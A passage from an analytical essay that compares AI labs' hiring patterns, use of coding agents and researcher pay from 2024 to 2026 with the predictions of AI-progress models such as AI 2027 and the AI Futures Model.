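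Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because Google's existing sales force sells its models. The newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* found that 36% of DeepMind's open roles were in research and 6% in sales and related work. It put the sales share at about 40% for both Anthropic and OpenAI, higher than Denain and Hutcheson's figures, perhaps because it defined the categories differently. The small research share at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore looks more like a result of building a sales force than of automating research.

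Commercial pressure also seems to be behind some reassignments. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly paused side projects and moved teams to speed up development in response to Google's Gemini 3. A month later, Anthropic set up a unit for experimental products and reassigned its chief product officer to help lead it.

### Programmers and junior staff

In AI 2027, hiring of new programmers nearly stops across the technology industry in July 2027, four months after OpenBrain gets a superhuman coder. The labs don't seem to have such a coder yet, so it's too early to tell whether this will happen. For now, Anthropic is hiring more technical people than before, even though Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to the company's filing.

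Wilmers and colleagues found that between early 2025 and mid-2026, junior programmers fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. Ads for junior jobs dropped especially sharply after December 2025. By April 2026, engineering and research teams had started giving these jobs lower priority.

Although juniors became a smaller share of Anthropic's technical staff, their number rose by about 80% if that staff grew about 2.75-fold over this period. The number of juniors hired fell unless total technical hiring more than tripled. Revelio's estimates imply that Anthropic added about 260 people in the first quarter of 2025 and about 820 in the first quarter of 2026, roughly three times as many. So Anthropic probably hired about as many junior technical people as before, or slightly fewer, and a much larger number of experienced ones.

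This fits AI 2027 fairly well, since that scenario describes turmoil in the market for junior software engineers in late 2026. Most of the other models treat everyone who writes code as interchangeable, so they include nothing comparable.

AI may not have caused all of the decline. New graduates made up just 7% of hires at the largest technology companies in 2024, according to the venture capital firm SignalFire. That was 25% less than in 2023 and less than half the 2019 level, according to Shibu's *AI Is Dramatically Decreasing Entry-Level Hiring at Big Tech Companies*. The decline therefore began well before coding agents could do much by themselves. SignalFire attributed the decline to tight budgets as well as AI, according to ITPro's *‘I don’t think this is on people’s radar’*.

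Tight budgets can't explain the falling share of juniors among Anthropic's hires, because the company tripled its staff. But a company growing that fast needs people who can run new teams straight away, so it might hire a smaller proportion of juniors even without AI. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that they had paused some AI training for safety reasons, but junior hiring had been falling for months by then.

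The most direct evidence that AI is a cause of reduced hiring comes from managers. In April 2026, around a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. This was strikingly early, given that in August 2025 Anthropic's engineers could fully hand over at most 20% of their tasks to AI, mostly tedious ones, according to Shibu.

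Even so, most managers didn't report hiring less, and those who did may be wrong about the reason. Anthropic also sells AI and released the report while preparing to sell shares, so it had an incentive to credit AI.

### Coders and researchers

At Anthropic, more of the machine learning managers than of the software engineering managers cut back on hiring. This seems to conflict with the AI Futures Model, in which AI replaces coders before it replaces the people who choose experiments, so you might expect software engineering managers to cut back first.

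Job titles are a poor guide to the work, though. Machine learning teams write a lot of code, and their managers may have cut back on people who would mostly have written it. The gap may also reflect how much each group uses AI. The research organizations had 19 agent hours for each human hour, compared with about six across the whole company.

The evidence on seniority fits the model better. Junior staff usually get well-defined tasks, while senior staff decide what to work on. According to Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*, Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for judgement and commitment rather than the specialized skills that AI has taken over. They also look for experience with AI tools, which they noted in about 5% of assessments for technical jobs in 2024 and three times as often by 2026.

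In the AI Futures Model, the value of an additional coder keeps rising until AI has mastered nearly all coding tasks, so a lab that hasn't reached that point should want more coders of every kind. A fall in junior hiring makes sense only if juniors can't do the coding tasks AI hasn't mastered. Experienced coders would then become more valuable and juniors less so, which the model can't show because it has only one kind of coder. The hiring record doesn't yet settle whether AI will displace coders before it displaces researchers.

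Staff categories are also becoming less informative, because people outside the technical departments now write software. At Anthropic, non-technical employees went from two coding-agent sessions a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. One sales representative took three to four hours to build a dashboard and a deal-tracking system. Wilmers and colleagues think this change explains part of the fall in the technical share of staff, but faster hiring in sales, finance and recruitment is a simpler explanation for most of it.

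### People and agents

In the AI 2027 scenario, every OpenBrain researcher manages a team of AI workers by January 2027. Anthropic seems to be on a similar schedule. Its agents began working more hours than its people in March 2026, and its engineers described becoming managers of agents, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes", all asking for attention.

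Spending on agents has grown even faster than their hours. In April 2026, the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at customer prices, exceeded its monthly personnel costs (excluding stock) for the first time. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

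People may already limit how much the agents get done. In interactive sessions at Anthropic, Claude spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. This is consistent with human review holding up the work, but a waiting agent uses hardly any chips, so the figure doesn't show how much research is lost to the delays.

Whether teams are getting smaller is much less clear. Engineers at Anthropic made about five times as many code contributions each in May 2026 as in December 2025. If the amount of work had stayed the same, the company could have managed with a fifth of its engineers. Instead it hired more, either because faster coding makes more projects worthwhile or because many of the extra contributions are worth little. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't, and found that adopters' code output rose sharply afterwards. But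 the engineers with the most to gain may have adopted agents first, and the comparison measures the amount of code rather than its value.

Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million in the latest 12 months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Meta makes about $3.2 million per employee and Google $2.5 million. Anthropic credits part of its high revenue per employee to its staff's use of Claude. But the company sells a product that runs on chips, and its spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, so its sales could outgrow its workforce even if no research team had changed in size. The number of people on each research project would be a better test of Claude's effect on research staffing.

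## Researcher pay from 2024 to 2026

Pay should show more clearly than headcount what researchers are worth to a lab, but the published figures are hard to compare. Some cover one year and others four, many consist largely of shares in companies that haven't gone public, and the largest come from news reports about private offers.

### From postdocs to superstars

In a May 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimates that an AI postdoc earns about $50,000 a year, an ordinary lab researcher about $1 million, and a superstar at a leading lab over $30 million. The postdoc figure comes from National Science Foundation data, the ordinary researcher figure from the pay listed for mid-level OpenAI researchers on the salary website Levels.fyi, and the superstar figure from news reports. Ho describes all of his numbers as ballpark estimates.

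The table puts them next to confirmed averages and reported offers.

| Group | Pay per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| University postdocs | about $50,000 | Estimate |
| Mid-level researchers at OpenAI | about $1 million | Estimate |
| All Anthropic staff, July to September 2026 | $1.3 million, without recent stock awards | Company filing |
| All staff at OpenAI's UK subsidiary, 2025 | $3.1 million | Company accounts |
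| Some top researchers | over $10 million | News reports |
| Superstar researchers | over $30 million | Estimate from news reports |
| Meta's largest packages, 2025 | up to $75 million ($300 million over four years) | News reports |

### Average pay at OpenAI and Anthropic

Company accounts contain confirmed pay figures, but these are averages that include sales and support staff. OpenAI's UK subsidiary had 110 employees on average in 2025 and spent about $3.1 million on each, up from $1.47 million in 2024, according to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). About $1.06 million of this was salary and about $2 million was shares. The salary figure may include one-off payments, since OpenAI gave some staff up to $1.5 million to stay, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

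The share figure is the cost that the company recorded for staff shares that year, not cash paid to employees, as Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* points out, and employees can sell the shares only when OpenAI arranges a sale to investors. Stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee across the company in 2025, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*, which also reports that top researchers' pay has risen 50% since 2022 and exceeds $10 million a year in some cases.

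Anthropic's figures come from documents for its planned stock market listing, beginning with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 staff, or $323,000 each. About $1.1 billion of that was stock, according to Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*. The rest, which includes benefits and payroll taxes, is about $460,000 per employee a year.

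These accounts leave out much of the stock that newer employees expect to receive. By the end of June, Anthropic had recorded no cost for its restricted stock units, which turn into shares only if the recipient stays long enough and the company goes public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic will record $23.7 billion of this cost after the listing, over an average of 2.1 years. That is roughly $2 million a year for each current employee, which would bring Anthropic's average fairly close to that of OpenAI's UK staff.

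### Meta's recruiting drive

In July 2025, Meta began hiring for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered researchers at rival labs as much as $300 million over four years. Some of the money replaced shares recruits gave up by leaving their old employers, so the full amount overstates their raise. But much of the pay was easier to turn into cash than the stock options other companies offered.

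The best-known figure, a $100 million signing bonus, came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that none of his people had accepted one so far. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) compares the companies' statements. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making such offers and thought they were cheap given the value these people create. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. Meta therefore seems to have made enormous offers, but these statements don't establish that $100 million was a typical bonus or a year's pay.

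Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a Meta package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later. The $1.5 billion figure comes from the offer he refused, not from his pay. Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models, reportedly got hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, and Apple chose not to match it.

Rivals responded by paying more to keep their staff and by recruiting from each other. OpenAI let new employees' stock options vest sooner, and xAI hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta. According to data that 宁明亮Seerning cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. High pay seems to have mostly moved researchers between employers, as you would expect when several labs want the same few people.

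### The second half of 2026

According to TechRadar, Anthropic's recorded personnel costs fell 8% between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $1.857 billion to $1.711 billion, though the company was still growing. This doesn't necessarily mean that pay was cut, because personnel costs other than stock rose to about $610 million, from an average of about $475 million in the first two quarters.

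The fall therefore almost certainly came from stock. In April, current and former employees and other shareholders sold shares worth $4.66 billion at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Anthropic counted money from a 2025 share buyback as part of its founders' pay, so it may have counted some of the money from the April sale too.

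Anthropic spent $489 million on staff in the third quarter of 2025. Its claim to have tripled in size suggests that it had about 1,770 employees then. If so, recorded pay per employee rose by only about 17% over the following year.

Pay that Anthropic hasn't yet recorded grew much faster than recorded pay. If the company had gone public on June 30, it would have had to record $2.9 billion for restricted stock units that staff had already earned. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* gives a later estimate of $8.2 billion for the day of the listing. The $5.3 billion increase is three times the third quarter's personnel costs. It may span more than one quarter, but it makes a fall in total pay very unlikely.

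Anthropic said in its filing that competition for qualified staff had increased considerably. In November, the investor Jason Calacanis claimed on a podcast that a new computer science graduate had received an offer of $40 million in shares over four years, according to 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026). This is an unconfirmed rumor, and even if true, one offer is weak evidence of what new graduates are offered in general.

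The value of existing shares has been less secure. Investors' expected valuation of Anthropic fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The expected value of employees' unsold shares therefore fell by about a quarter, even if their pay stayed the same. OpenAI's staff will have to wait longer to sell their shares freely because the company has postponed its listing until 2027.

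### AI scientists' earnings from 2001 to 2021

The best long-run evidence comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which matched authors of scientific papers to US Census records of jobs and earnings. It followed 42,000 people who published more in AI or a closely related field than in any other.

| Earnings in 2015 dollars | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
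| Top 1% in industry | $595,000 (2001) | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Top 1% in universities | $301,000 (2001) | $392,000 (2021) |
| Average man in industry | $120,000 (2001–2010) | $158,000 (2011–2021) |
| Average woman in industry | $88,000 (2001–2010) | $113,000 (2011–2021) |

The top 1% in industry earned more than three times as much in 2021 as in 2001, while average pay rose by around 30% from one decade to the next. The steep rise at the top began in the early 2010s, when neural networks rapidly improved at recognizing images. From 2001 to 2021, the real earnings of the average AI academic fell by 22%, partly because the field gained many doctoral students and adjunct teachers.

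Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved from one university to another in the same year. Three years later, the earnings of those who went to industry had grown 63% more. Among scientists in all fields, the difference was 23%. The researchers who went to industry also published 64% fewer papers a year but obtained over six times as many patents.

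Payroll records like those used for taxes are far more reliable than news reports or salary websites, but they understate top pay. They include exercised stock options and vested shares, but not options that people still hold. The study also leaves out engineers who have never published, and its data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and Meta's recruiting drive.

### How the predictions compare with the record

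Most of the models imply that researchers' pay rises while AI can do only part of their work. Pay has risen, and the average at OpenAI's UK subsidiary doubled in 2025. But automation can't explain much of the increase so far. As late as February 2026, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research work. Even in Tadepalli's model, where people are a strong bottleneck, a researcher adds only about 30% more progress once AI can do a fifth of the tasks.

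The rising monetary value of research is a better explanation, although pay hasn't kept up with it. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same period in 2025. If all $5.3 billion of unrecorded stock belongs to the third quarter, pay per head rose at most fivefold. Either each employee now adds much less to progress, or Anthropic pays its staff well below what they are worth to it, and pay figures aren't enough to determine which.

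The second prediction is that top researchers' pay will rise faster than everyone else's. This clearly happened between 2001 and 2021, but the evidence since then is mixed. Meta's offers suggest the gap has widened further. But the reported 50% rise in top researchers' pay since 2022 is much smaller than the doubling of average pay at OpenAI's UK subsidiary in a single year. These two figures measure different things, and no lab has published its median pay for researchers.

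| Prediction | Models that imply it | Record up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rises while AI does part of the research | All except the software intelligence explosion models | Fits, but revenue and competition explain it at least as well |
| Top pay grows faster than median pay | AI 2027, AI Futures Model | Clear until 2021, uncertain since |
| Median and top pay move together | Compute-centric, Tadepalli, METR's simpler model | Doesn't fit before 2021 |
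| Pay falls once AI can do nearly all research | All except METR's simpler model | Too early to test |

The third row is weak evidence against the models it lists, because they treat all researchers as interchangeable for simplicity, and the gap between top and average pay began to widen long before AI could do any research. Pay therefore doesn't yet distinguish between the models, and it isn't evidence that automation has already made researchers more or less valuable.

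### Other reasons for high pay

Competition between labs is probably the best-supported explanation for the largest offers. A lab in a race considers both what a person would add and what it would lose if a rival hired them. 宁明亮Seerning argues that the extra pay therefore goes to whatever work is currently the tightest bottleneck and will disappear when the bottleneck moves. Competition would explain why OpenAI paid people to stay, and it would also mean that top pay should fall if labs agreed to slow down, even if they kept all their customers. The training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August 2026 were too short to test this prediction.

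Labs can easily afford such offers. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on datacenters and chips this year, and $75 million is about 0.01% of that. But this doesn't explain why labs have to pay so much.

Market size explains the longer trend better. Top pay in industry rose sharply when AI became useful in products with huge numbers of users, and the gap between top industry and university pay grew by 400% for AI scientists, compared with 75% for all scientists. If market size is the main cause, top pay should follow a lab's revenue or number of users, whether or not rivals are close behind.

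Trade secrets matter too, but they can't explain the 63% gain among researchers leaving universities, who had no lab secrets. Secrets also go out of date, so if labs were mainly paying for them, someone who left a rival last month would get a much better offer than an equally good researcher who left two years ago.

宁明亮Seerning cites a median tenure of 0.8 years for Anthropic's researchers. The number of researchers there grew about 2.5-fold in a year, and at that rate the median would be about nine months even if nobody ever left. The short median is therefore weak evidence that departing researchers spread secrets quickly.

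Some of the most misleading pay figures come from gains in share prices. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, joined in 2024 with options to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. His reported pay for 2025 was $720,250. Mint reports that the company assumed a share price of $74 in its filing, which would make the options worth about $1 billion. Rao isn't a researcher, so this gain doesn't show what one more researcher adds.

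### Better measures of pay

To exclude such gains, you would value shares on the day the lab offers them and divide by the number of years it takes to earn them. This can still understate offers at a fast-growing private company. Anthropic granted options at $2.38 a share in June 2025 and valued a share at $17.66 by December, so staff who expected some of that increase were accepting a better offer than its official value suggested.

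Labs would also have to publish this measure separately for coders and for people who choose experiments, at the same level of seniority. Otherwise, average pay would rise whenever a lab hired fewer juniors, as Anthropic has done. A race or a growing market could raise pay for both groups, but neither alone would make coders' pay fall while experienced researchers' pay kept rising, so that pattern would be evidence for the AI Futures Model.

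The share of labor spending that goes to people rather than AI would be a better test than salaries. Rai's reported figures for Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, are part of the data needed to calculate this share.

If the 250-fold growth between January and September was steady, internal use was worth about $5 billion a month by September, more than the $3.7 billion a month that Anthropic earned on average from customers this year. That seems too high, so a large part of the growth probably came before April. If use hardly grew after April, when it overtook personnel costs excluding stock, it was worth about $160 million a month. People's share of the combined spending was at least 95% in January. By September it would be 78% if use hardly grew after April, or 10% if growth was steady.

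A fall in people's share is evidence against METR's simpler model, in which the share is constant. In Tadepalli's model, people get at least 81% when AI can do half the tasks and AI labor is at least ten times human labor, so a share near 10% would be strong evidence against it. But Anthropic's figures cover the whole company, including sales teams that use Claude, and leave out the unrecorded stock. A proper test would need monthly figures for research alone, with Claude's use valued at what Anthropic could have earned by selling that computing capacity.
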